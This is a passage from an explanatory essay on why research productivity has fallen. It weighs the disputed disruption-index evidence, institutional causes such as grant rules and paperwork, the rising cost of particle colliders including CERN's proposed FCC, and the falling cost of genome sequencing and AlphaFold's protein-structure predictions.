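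Average disruption scores fell in every field. They dropped from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year hardly changed. Their share shrank because scientists published many more other papers.

The number of scientists grew over the period, so the stable number of highly disruptive papers suggests that research productivity fell. The average disruptiveness score is a worse guide because it can fall just because scientists publish more. Suppose 1,000 scientists publish 1,000 papers a year, 50 of them highly disruptive. If they split the same work into 2,000 papers and 50 are still highly disruptive, the disruptive share drops from 5 to 2.5 percent, although the scientists have discovered just as much. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews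 2025) reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that the number of papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023.

### Missing references

If a database contains no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. If the example paper's reference list were missing, its score would rise from 0.17 to 1, because all five papers that cite it would count towards F.

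In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 in the 2023 data. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the published histograms, though the averages still included them. They make up less than 5 percent of the total, but most other scores are close to zero, so each year's average depends heavily on how many works score 1. When Holst and colleagues removed these works, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

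They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Old records are more often incomplete, so better record-keeping over the years would look like a decline in disruption.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that this check used the wrong database. The 100 papers came from SciSciNet, while the 2023 study relied mainly on Web of Science. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 papers and had references for 45 of them, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three for different reasons. SciSciNet also has about three times as many works without references, partly because it includes editorials and other items that rarely cite anything. Some pioneering work also cites no predecessors, including several founding patents in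 biotechnology that list no earlier patents, so deleting every record without references would remove real disruption along with the errors.

Park and colleagues then ran their critics' statistical model, which adjusts for works with no references, on the original data. The predicted score of a paper still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They consider this large because it is close to the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). But that gap is small, so the index only weakly separates Nobel-winning papers from others. The drop of 0.082 is also only about a fifth of the declines in the original averages, which were 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. The rest of the decline disappears once the model accounts for missing references and for changes in how scientists publish and cite.

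The patent data also omit references to anything from before 1976, so the earliest patents in the sample seem to build on very little. When Macher, Rutzer and Weder added the older patents back, the average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, according to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*. With those patents included, the average fell only to 0.04 by 2005.

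### Longer reference lists

Scientists also cite far more works than they used to. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). As reference lists grow, more papers will happen to cite something in a given paper's reference list without citing the paper itself. That increases R and pulls the disruption score towards zero.

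| The example paper | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a complete record | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| With its reference list missing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With many more citations to its references | 3 | 2 | 25 | 0.03 |

A larger R can't turn a positive score negative, though, and positive scores have become less common. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of papers scoring above zero fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020.

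Longer reference lists may also explain some of this, because they give later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 2 percent chance of also citing any given item on its list. The chance of citing at least one item is 13 percent for a list of 7 and 64 percent for a list of 51. Even ignoring R, the expected score would fall from 0.74 to −0.29, with no change in the quality of the work.

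Petersen and colleagues tested their explanation with simulated citation networks, in which the average score fell about as much as the real one while reference lists grew, and recovered when the lists stopped growing. They also compared two formats of the journal *PNAS*, one of which allowed longer articles with 39 percent more references. Articles in the longer format scored slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference. Both formats already had scores near zero, so the comparison confirms the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size over the whole postwar period.

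For the third test, they analysed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and found almost no trend after adjusting for references, citations and team size. Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, object that the steepest decline came before 1995. They also point out that the sample excluded papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, and that these may include much of the disruptive work.

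### Where the dispute stood in 2026

*Nature* published the critique by Holst and colleagues on 12 August 2026, together with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. The critique's title now says only that data errors "can partially drive" the measured decline, whereas the earlier draft's title called them its hidden drivers. Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. Park's business school, INSEAD, announced that the decline remains large and that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were not research. The two sides also disagree about whether Holst and colleagues correctly reconstructed the Web of Science data, which are not openly available.

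INSEAD also cites more than 100 other studies that found a decline. Wu and colleagues list 105 studies on the question, of which a large majority report a decline. Many apply the same index to the same few databases, so they may share the index's faults. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. One study of the wording of American patents found that their disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints by measuring how much each item resembles the others. But the first items in any such collection have few predecessors to resemble, which could make early work look more original than it was.

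But disruption rose in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research. This is some evidence against a purely mechanical explanation, because a mechanical cause should affect most fields in a similar way.

A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation even with perfect data. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises an argument by Jens Newig and colleagues that a good review article can score as disruptive because later authors cite it instead of the studies it covers. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) uses the index to rank countries. Iraq came first, with 57.5 percent of its papers scoring above zero, followed by Nigeria with 56 percent, while China had 26.9 percent. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that high scores partly reflect the citation habits of small or poorly funded research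 systems.

*Citations Are Late* (2026), which tests ways to detect scientific change earlier, treats it as settled that the measured decline in disruptiveness depends on how researchers build the index. Disruptiveness probably did decline, but by much less than the 2023 averages suggest, and the size of the decline is a poor measure of how much scientists discover. *Science is getting harder* compares several indicators and reaches a similar view of research productivity. The number of papers shows no slowdown, but discoveries that replace older ones have not kept pace with the number of scientists. If so, the explanation may lie in the problems themselves or in the institutions that organise the work.

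### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Benjamin Jones, 2009; not the Charles Jones of the growth model) offers the best-developed version of the harder-problems explanation. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scientists can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research. They can also specialise more narrowly, but then they need colleagues to cover the rest of a problem, so teams get larger. Both responses reduce what one person can achieve alone.

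Jones tested this on a large set of inventors and found that their age at first invention, specialisation and team size all rose over time. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with a deeper body of knowledge, as the theory predicts, though age at first invention varied little between fields. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors had become much less productive when young than their predecessors a century earlier, and did not make up for it later in life. This decline in early productivity closely followed changes in the age at which people finished their doctorates.

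Starting careers later can't by itself explain much of the decline in research productivity. A scientist who retires at 65 and starts independent work at 35 instead of 30 loses 14 percent of a career. The loss is greater if scientists are most inventive when young, but even losing half of all useful years would only halve research productivity, which has fallen 41-fold in the US economy since the 1930s. If the burden of knowledge explains most of that decline, it must work mainly through narrow expertise and the difficulty of combining it in teams, and those effects are much harder to measure.

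Institutions can also cause late starts and big teams. If universities train more scientists than they can employ, young researchers will wait longer for a permanent post, regardless of how much there is to learn. Evidence from inventors helps here because many work for companies and do not depend on university posts or government grants.

### Older investigators

Biomedical scientists in American universities depend heavily on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The average age of a scientist leading an NIH project for the first time rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008, according to *A New Golden Age* (2026), a report from the White House science office. The average for all project leaders rose from 39 to 51.

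A growing burden of knowledge could explain why newcomers start six years later, but it is a weaker explanation for the twelve-year rise in the overall average age. The larger rise suggests that established scientists were also keeping their grants for longer, or that newcomers had become a smaller share of the total.

Unexpected deaths provide some of the best evidence that established scientists hold others back. When a star biomedical researcher dies, people outside the star's circle publish more in the field, and their papers are unusually likely to become highly cited. The White House report and Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) both use this finding to support an institutional explanation. Harder problems alone do not easily explain the finding, since a researcher's death does not make the field's problems easier.

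Evidence on ageing in general is weaker. A 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, described in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, links older scientific workforces to less disruptive work. Cui and colleagues also found that American papers began citing slightly older literature than British ones after the United States ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994, and they attribute the difference to that change. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was only about 0.3 years and was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. References have been getting older in both countries for decades.

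### Grants and paperwork

A young scientist may spend two to four months on an NIH proposal, and one who applies in February is unlikely to get an answer by the end of the year. The White House report cites a study in which investigators spent nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. The report also counts at least 270 new federal requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025.

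If scientists once had no paperwork and now spend half their research time on it, paperwork has at most halved their output. That would be a huge waste, but it would explain only a small part of a decline as large as the fall in research productivity across the US economy.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) surveyed professors at about 150 American institutions and asked how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. They estimated that the median professor would give up $68 to avoid one hour of administration, but only 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding.

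The researchers used such answers to infer how productive professors believe themselves to be. By this measure, a professor at the 90th percentile of a broad field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Given differences that large, Bertolotti and colleagues estimate that the best possible allocation of money and time among professors would raise total scientific output to about 2.6 times its current level. They treat this as an upper bound because it depends on hypothetical choices and on professors' opinions of themselves.

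Misallocation can explain the fall in research productivity only if it has become worse. The estimate describes waste at one point in time, and the same level of waste in 1960 would have reduced productivity then too. If American science had gone from perfect allocation to today's, and from no paperwork to paperwork taking up half of all research time, the two changes together would account for about a fivefold decline.

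Short grants may discourage ambitious work too. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared ordinary grants with longer funding that tolerates early failure. According to the White House report, research on such funding shows that scientists who receive it produce more hits and more misses. Funders choose these scientists carefully, so a comparison has to separate the effect of the money from the effect of picking bold people. The result is also more useful for improving science than for explaining its past decline in productivity, unless funders used to be more patient.

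### Pressure to publish and crowded fields

Universities reward scientists for publications and citations. Works in Progress argues that these numbers may once have tracked good work but became less reliable when they turned into targets. Scientists can publish more by lowering their standards or by dividing one project into several papers. One attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies reproduced the results of fewer than 40. Counting papers overstates how much such unreliable research adds to knowledge. But one replication project can't show whether reliability has declined, and only a decline would help explain falling research productivity.

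The growth of science may cause problems even if every scientist has good incentives. In a 2021 study of large fields, Johan Chu and James Evans found that as a field grows, attention settles on a fixed set of famous papers, and new work is less likely to displace them. Even successful new papers tend to get a burst of citations instead of gaining a following gradually. The White House report describes research on the same pattern.

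A plausible reason is that reading time does not grow with the literature. A scientist who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only 0.2 percent of one that publishes 100,000. Scientists who can't read everything will rely on the papers their colleagues already know, so a good new idea may go unnoticed.

Crowding doesn't fit neatly into either explanation, because it can occur even if problems have not become harder and no rule or funding agency has changed for the worse. It is more like duplication, the λ in the growth equation, because adding scientists to a field brings a less than proportional gain. If so, spreading researchers across more fields could help where adding money to existing fields would not. The evidence for crowding also consists of citation patterns, so it shares some weaknesses with the disruption index.

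### The White House diagnosis

The White House report, which science office director Michael Kratsios submitted in July 2026, firmly blames institutions. It accepts that a slowdown in mature fields may be inevitable, but argues that people have often thought a field was exhausted when progress had only paused. A professor once told the young Max Planck that physics was nearly complete, and Planck's work later helped start quantum mechanics.

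Planck's story is a good reason to expect new fields, but it does not show that grant rules caused the decline in existing ones. Some of the report's evidence fits its diagnosis poorly. The report cites the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips as a sign of an increasingly rigid system, but that figure measures private companies' spending. It describes drug approvals as flat, when they have nearly doubled since the 2000s. It also blames diversity criteria in grant decisions, but by the report's own figures those criteria expanded mainly between 2021 and 2024, long after research productivity began to fall.

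Several of its recommendations would address the problems above more directly. One would let a single reviewer secure funding for an unusual proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes. Others would speed up decisions on small grants and give individual scientists more long-term funding. The report also recommends that agencies run controlled experiments on their own funding methods, which could eventually show how much the rules matter.

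A 2025 executive order set standards for reproducible and transparent research, and by July 2026 the government had launched X-Labs, which temporarily bring scientists and engineers together to work on a specific bottleneck. Both changes are too recent to have affected measured progress.

### Private firms and other countries

Research productivity has also fallen in industry, where academic rules do not apply. Chipmakers and seed companies have no tenure committees, and drug companies face strict regulators but not NIH grant panels. According to the White House report, American companies spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined.

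Problems at universities could still affect companies, which use academic discoveries and hire university-trained people. Works in Progress makes a related argument that research as a whole would suffer if talented people moved from productive corporate laboratories to less productive universities. American universities had about 80,000 teaching staff in the 1930s and have more than 1.5 million now, while many of the great corporate laboratories have closed. But company spending on basic research has grown rapidly over the past two decades, and the shift towards universities cannot explain why chipmakers' own research became less productive.

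The timing is also a problem for the institutional explanation, because the best-documented institutional changes came after productivity had begun to fall. Drug approvals per dollar had been falling since 1950, and research productivity in the US economy since the 1930s. The rise in investigators' ages dates from 1980 in the NIH figures, and the count of new grant requirements begins in 1991. Earlier institutional changes may also have mattered.

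Research productivity also fell across the 18 rich countries that Ekerdt and Wu studied. American grant rules cannot have directly caused this wider decline, because other countries have their own funding systems. Pressure to publish is a more plausible cause, since scientists everywhere compete for space in the same journals. The burden of knowledge applies in all countries, and in companies as well as universities. So does the lower average ability that comes with drawing more people into research.

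The evidence therefore favours harder problems as the main cause of the long decline, with institutions making it worse. Reform could still achieve a lot. Freeing scientists from all their paperwork would roughly double their research time, which would otherwise require hiring twice as many scientists. But this gain could happen only once. If research productivity in their fields then kept halving every 13 years, as it has in the US economy, progress would be back to its old pace after 13 years.

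## Particle colliders and the rising price of an experiment

In particle physics, much of the cost of research goes to the machine rather than the researchers' time. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wants to build a new collider for about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). It could start running in the late 2040s.

Physicists need such machines because energy can turn into mass, following Einstein's equation E = mc², and they measure both in electronvolts. The Higgs boson, discovered at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2012, has a mass of 125 billion electronvolts (GeV), so a collision with less energy can't make one. The LHC's protons collide with a total of almost 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), but each proton consists of smaller particles that share its energy, and the two that collide usually carry only a small part of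 the total. Zimmermann (2018), in *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*, expects a 100 TeV proton collider to reach new particles with masses up to about 30 TeV.

### Why the rings keep growing

A circular collider sends particles around the same track many times, adding energy on each lap while magnets bend their path. The more energy a particle has, the harder it is to bend:

maximum energy ∝ magnetic field × bending radius

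Doubling a collider's energy requires magnets twice as strong or a ring twice as large. The 100 TeV design that Zimmermann describes has a ring 3.7 times as long as the LHC's and magnets 1.9 times as strong, which together give about 7 times the energy.

Electrons face another limit, because particles radiate energy as they turn. The loss per lap rises with the fourth power of a particle's energy, and light particles lose far more than heavy ones. By the formulas in *The International Linear Collider* (2007), a 100 GeV electron in a ring the size of the LHC's would lose about 2 percent of its energy on every lap, while a 7 TeV proton loses less than a billionth. A larger ring reduces the loss because its bend is gentler. A straight accelerator avoids the bend, but it can use each beam only once.

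### Cheaper energy, more expensive machines

In 1932, Ernest Lawrence's first practical cyclotron, 32 centimetres across, accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts. The LHC gives each proton over 5 million times as much energy. Zimmermann attributes much of the gain to larger machines, and a factor of 100 to 1,000 to better technology.

One early advance was strong focusing. Before 1952, magnets held the beam together so weakly that it needed a wide pipe inside a huge, expensive magnet. Physicists thought this would limit accelerators to around 10 GeV, according to *Collider Experiment*. Nicholas Christofilos and, separately, three American physicists then worked out that magnets with alternating gradients could keep the beam narrow.

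Colliding two beams head-on was another advance. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward, and the energy available for new particles grows only with the square root of the beam's energy. Palmer and Gallardo calculate in *High Energy Colliders* that a beam hitting a stationary target would need about 100,000 TeV to match the LHC. Later machines also used superconducting magnets, which produce stronger fields.

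In 2008 prices, the cost per GeV of collision energy fell 200-fold, from about 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which started in 1959, to 0.3 million for the LHC. The LHC still cost about ten times as much in total, because its collision energy is roughly 2,000 times the 7 GeV or so available when the Proton Synchrotron's beam hit a stationary target.

These two machines imply a β of about 0.3, close to the value for chips. Each doubling of energy made the machine about 23 percent more expensive. The comparison is rough because the LHC reused an existing tunnel, and it ignores how much longer the LHC took to build.

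In *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, Shiltsev (2014) found a similar pattern across 17 accelerators that laboratories had built or carefully costed. Cost rose roughly with the square root of tunnel length, energy and electric power, so a machine four times as large on all three measures would cost about twice as much in total and half as much per TeV.

The table uses Shiltsev's figures for the LHC and the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a cancelled American project. The estimates for CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider (FCC) come from *On the Feasibility of Future Colliders* (Roser, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022), by a task force of accelerator physicists. All costs are in 2021 dollars.

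| Machine | Collision energy | Ring | Cost | Cost per TeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 14 TeV | 27 km | $8–13 billion | $0.6–1 billion |
| SSC | 40 TeV | 83 km | $23–30 billion | $0.6–0.8 billion |
| FCC with protons | 100 TeV | 91 km | $30–50 billion | $0.3–0.5 billion |
| FCC with electrons | 0.24 TeV | 91 km | $12–18 billion | $50–75 billion |

The FCC estimates leave out contingency and inflation during construction, which would add roughly 55 percent by the task force's multipliers. Cost per TeV is useful only for comparing proton machines, because electrons, unlike protons, have no known parts to share their energy. Physicists also want the electron machine for precise measurements, not record energies.

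The US Congress cancelled the SSC in 1993, after construction had begun in Texas. CERN's member states approved the LHC 14 months later. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) argues that the two projects differed in the willingness to see them through. Price must have mattered too, since the SSC would have cost more than twice as much as the LHC. Work on the SSC's magnets helped reduce the cost per GeV of later machines, according to *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020).

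CERN still had to cut about 800 permanent posts to afford the LHC. Finding enough specialists is also difficult. Shiltsev cites an estimate that the proposed International Linear Collider would need 13,000 person-years of work over eight years, or about 1,600 people at a time. In 2014 he estimated the world's accelerator workforce at 4,000 to 4,500.

Projects also take longer. The Proton Synchrotron was running five years after CERN's founding in 1954, while the LHC took about 15 years from approval to operation. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) reports that collider energy rose 100-fold over five decades, but that growth has slowed drastically since the early 1990s. Under its plan, CERN would use the new tunnel for electrons before protons, so the LHC's energy record could last well into the second half of this century.

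### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) sets out the two stages. The first, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. The second would collide protons at around 100 TeV. In November 2025 the CERN Council, which represents the member states, concluded that the study justified further work.

On 22 May 2026 the CERN Council adopted a new European strategy that makes FCC-ee the preferred successor to the LHC. *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (CERN Council, 2026) describes the strategy as a scientific vision, not a funding decision, and sets a goal of deciding on construction by 2028. The fallback is a reduced FCC-ee that would cost only about 15 percent less, with two experiments instead of four, less accelerating power and no study of top quarks.

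CERN can't pay for the project from its current budget. The Council has asked management to seek pledges from member states, other countries and the European Union. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has questioned whether the project is affordable. Existing experiments are short of money too. The United Kingdom withdrew support for an upgrade to LHCb, one of the LHC's experiments, and the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined scientists in condemning the decision, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026).

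China's alternative, the Circular Electron Positron Collider, would have a similar ring, about 100 kilometres around. In 2022 its designers estimated that it would cost $4.6 billion, but Roser and colleagues estimated $12 billion to $18 billion, the same as for FCC-ee. They assumed the same component prices in every country, so cheaper Chinese manufacturing may explain part of the gap. They judged that both projects needed at most two more years of preliminary research.

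A muon collider could reach high energies for less money. Muons are about 200 times as heavy as electrons, so they radiate far less, and unlike protons, they have no known parts to share their energy. Roser and colleagues estimate that a 10 TeV muon collider, which they put in the same class as a 100 TeV proton machine, would cost $12 billion to $18 billion. But muons at rest decay in about two millionths of a second, so the machine has to form them into a beam and accelerate them almost immediately. The task force expected preliminary research to take more than ten years and any results to take more than 25. The 2026 strategy supports further research on muon beams and recommends working with an American programme.

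### Is FCC-ee worth its price?

When CERN built the LHC, physicists had good reason to expect it to find either the Higgs boson or something else that did the same job. They have no comparable reason to expect a new particle from FCC-ee.

Supporters reply that the machine would produce valuable measurements even without a discovery. The upgraded LHC should measure the strength of some of the Higgs boson's interactions to within a few percent. Roser and colleagues consider a precision of tenths of a percent a meaningful target for the next machine. Reaching it would take at least a million Higgs bosons. A small deviation from theory could point to particles too heavy for the collider to make.

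Dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers detect through its gravity, is a weaker argument for this stage. Two of the simplest candidates would have masses of 1.1 and 2.8 TeV, and Roser and colleagues estimate that finding them would take an electron or muon collider of more than 5 or 6 TeV. FCC-ee could reach only about 0.4 TeV, though it might still find other kinds of dark matter.

CERN (2026) also expects FCC-ee to train thousands of scientists, engineers and technicians. CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, points to possible benefits from better superconductors and to the World Wide Web, which began at the laboratory. Such benefits justify a collider only if the same money spent directly on training or technology would achieve less.

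Most objections to FCC-ee concern other uses for the money. European governments also have to pay for defence and ageing populations, and physicists have cheaper ways to study neutrinos and search for dark matter. In 2014 Shiltsev estimated that the world spent about $3 billion a year on particle physics and could devote a third of that to one new collider. FCC-ee would use roughly that whole share for 15 years.

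Cancelling the FCC would also do harm. Canelli, who supports the project, recalls that the loss of the SSC fractured American physicists' long-term plans. FCC-ee is easier to justify as a measuring instrument than as a search for new particles, so a government that mainly wants discoveries has good reason to hesitate.

### What better ideas could save

In one of the task force's cost models, research before construction accounts for only about 7 percent of a collider's price, labour for 26 percent, and hardware and construction contracts for over 60 percent. But the results of that research can lower the price by far more than 7 percent, as the 200-fold fall in the cost per GeV shows.

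Magnets are an obvious place to cut costs. An LHC bending magnet cost about 1 million francs in 2000, split about equally between superconductor, structure and assembly. The planners of the 100 TeV machine hope to pay 2 million francs for each of its stronger magnets, but existing technology costs about twice as much per kilometre as that price implies.

Plasma acceleration could make colliders shorter. A laser or particle beam creates a wave in a gas of charged particles, and the wave pulls electrons along. Zimmermann reports that plasma and similar methods could provide 10 to 1,000 times as much acceleration per metre as conventional equipment, but cost at least as much for the same energy. A plasma collider would need a laser that fires about 50,000 times a second, while a powerful laser at one American laboratory fires once a second. Because the technology is so uncertain, Roser and colleagues'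 estimate for a 3 TeV version ranges from $12 billion to $80 billion. But test equipment costs millions instead of billions, so physicists can afford to try many designs before building a collider.

Better data analysis can get more useful collisions out of the same machine. Bunches of protons cross inside the LHC's detectors about 40 million times a second, far too often to record everything, so an automatic system called a trigger selects which collisions to keep. If the trigger and later analysis together recovered 40 percent of the useful collisions, a perfect system would provide 2.5 times as much data, and any further gain would require more collisions.

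### What still takes time and money

Random error falls with the square root of the number of collisions, so halving it takes four times as many collisions. The collision rate also has to rise with the square of the energy for the heaviest detectable mass to rise in proportion to energy. Going from 14 to 100 TeV would take about 50 times the collision rate, though physicists could get 70 percent of the increase in detectable mass with a far lower rate.

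Engineers can raise a collider's collision rate, but collecting the data still takes years and a lot of electricity. CERN is upgrading the LHC to deliver more than five times as much data, which it plans to collect between 2030 and 2041. The proposed FCC-ee collider would use about 290 megawatts of electricity.

The task force estimated that once a design is ready, construction would take 7 to 10 years for FCC-ee and 10 to 15 years for the 100 TeV machine, assuming that only technical work limits the schedule.

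A count of researchers misses most of these costs. If a collider costs $15 billion and a year of skilled work costs $200,000, the 26 percent of the price that goes to labour pays for about 20,000 person-years. Economists calculate effective researchers by dividing the whole price by the wage, which here gives 75,000. That figure includes the equipment, but only by converting it into another 55,000 person-years of work, which couldn't replace a tunnel and its magnets.

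A collider, unlike a chip factory, makes nothing to sell, so its entire cost is a research cost. Neither way of counting researchers includes the years they spend waiting for a new collider. A physicist who finishes a doctorate in 2026 would be around 50 when FCC-ee produced its first collisions.

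## Genome sequencing and protein structures: tools that cut the cost of discovery

While colliders were getting more expensive, two of biology's basic tools became much cheaper. The first human genome sequence cost at least $500 million, and one now costs a few hundred dollars or less. Computers can also predict protein shapes that might have taken a laboratory years to work out.

A cheaper tool lets scientists study a whole class of questions they could not afford to study before. A laboratory with $1 million can make ten measurements at $100,000 each, or a thousand at $1,000 each. In the growth equation, such a tool raises the scale constant α, as hybrid corn did for plant breeding.

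### Reading a genome

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a long string made up of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. No machine can read it from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read each piece, and use computers to fit the results together.

The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, had to map the chromosomes as well as sequence them, to know where each piece of DNA belonged. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The more familiar $2.7 billion is total US funding for the project, which also covered new technology, other species and research on ethics.

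The project used a method named after the biochemist Frederick Sanger. Technicians copy a piece of DNA many times, adding a few altered bases that stop the copying at random points. Sorting the copies by length reveals the order of the bases. The method can read stretches of 500 to 600 bases, but each machine can handle only a few pieces at once.

Second-generation machines process millions of pieces of DNA in parallel. Big Think describes the method used by Illumina, the largest manufacturer. Technicians split the DNA into single strands, break these into short fragments and lay them out on a glass surface. The machine then copies all the fragments at the same time, and a camera detects each base as it joins. The reads are only 75 to 150 bases long, so the machine has to cover the genome about 30 times, compared with 6 times for the Sanger method, but it is still far cheaper.

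NHGRI's sequencing centres began reporting costs for the new machines in January 2008. The table uses the cost series from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* by Wetterstrand and LoTempio.

| Period | Cost of a human genome | Total fall | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 920-fold | 5 months |
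| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14-fold | 34 months |

Part of the drop in sequencing costs after 2007 came from the Human Genome Project, which produced a reference genome. The later cost figures are for laboratories that compare their reads with that reference, which takes less sequencing than assembling a genome from scratch.

NHGRI's spending on its sequencing centres peaked at $199 million in 2002, enough to sequence about three genomes at that year's cost. The $60 million it spent in 2020 would have paid for roughly 80,000.

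The latest figures are harder to compare because they are companies' prices. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Element Biosciences has launched a benchtop machine that the company says can sequence a genome for $100. Ultima Genomics announced the same price for a larger machine in 2022, but in 2023 the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large British genomics centre, was still paying about $500. Oxford Nanopore, whose machines read much longer pieces, is aiming for around $345, according to Biocompare. Companies differ in which expenses they include, so a genome probably costs a laboratory at least $100 in 2026. The cost has fallen by a factor of at least a million since the first genome.

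### From sequence to shape

Cheap sequencing created a backlog of proteins whose structures were unknown. Genes specify proteins, which are chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions. A gene's DNA sequence gives the order of the amino acids, but not the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. That shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. By the early 2020s, databases held hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but laboratories had worked out the structures of fewer than 0.1 percent of them.

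The main experimental method is X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify a protein, grow it into a crystal and fire X-rays at it. The crystal scatters the rays into a pattern that a computer can use to reconstruct the positions of the atoms. But detectors record the strength of the scattered waves and not their timing, so researchers usually need the known structure of a similar protein as a starting point.

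Solving one protein structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 to $300,000, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026). Many attempts fail, often because the protein won't crystallise. Even a large American programme designed to solve structures efficiently succeeded for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected, at $66,000 to $138,000 per structure.

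Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) does not require crystals. Researchers freeze many copies of a protein in a thin film of ice and photograph them with an electron microscope. The copies lie at different angles, so a computer can combine hundreds of thousands of flat images into a three-dimensional one. The pictures were too blurred for most purposes until detectors and software improved in the 2010s.

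Cryo-EM made it possible to study many large protein complexes and proteins embedded in cell membranes, which crystallography handles badly. It expanded what researchers could study more than it cut costs, since the microscopes cost millions of dollars. Of the new structures from 2017 to early 2024 examined in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), nearly three quarters still came from crystallography and 22 percent from cryo-EM.

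AlphaFold2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence without a new experiment. It relies heavily on comparing related proteins from many species. When two parts of a protein chain touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other as the protein evolves. AlphaFold2 can use these paired mutations to estimate which parts lie close together and build a shape that fits.

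Hill and Stein trace the progress of protein structure prediction through a competition in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed correctly, and the judges treat 90 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, the winning team's average rarely passed 40. An earlier version of AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached almost 90 in 2020. Google DeepMind put 365,000 predictions online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

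These predictions were nearly free for users, but the data behind them were expensive to produce. AlphaFold2 was trained on about 170,000 experimental structures that researchers had deposited since the 1970s in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Reproducing them at $100,000 each would cost $17 billion, although many are near-copies that took less work. AlphaFold2 also needed the huge collection of related sequences that cheap sequencing had made available.

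The predictions do not replace every experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug developer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule binds to it. AlphaFold3, released in 2024, can model proteins together with other molecules.

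### What AlphaFold changed in research

Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at about the same rate after July 2021, but their methods changed. Among crystallography projects on proteins with no similar solved structure, more than half of those that started from a template were using an AlphaFold prediction by early 2024.

To measure AlphaFold's effect on other research, Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 well-documented proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure when the predictions came out, so AlphaFold added little information about them. For the rest, it supplied the first structure. Papers about these unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers about the solved ones, with the gap reaching 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes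 AlphaFold a likely cause.

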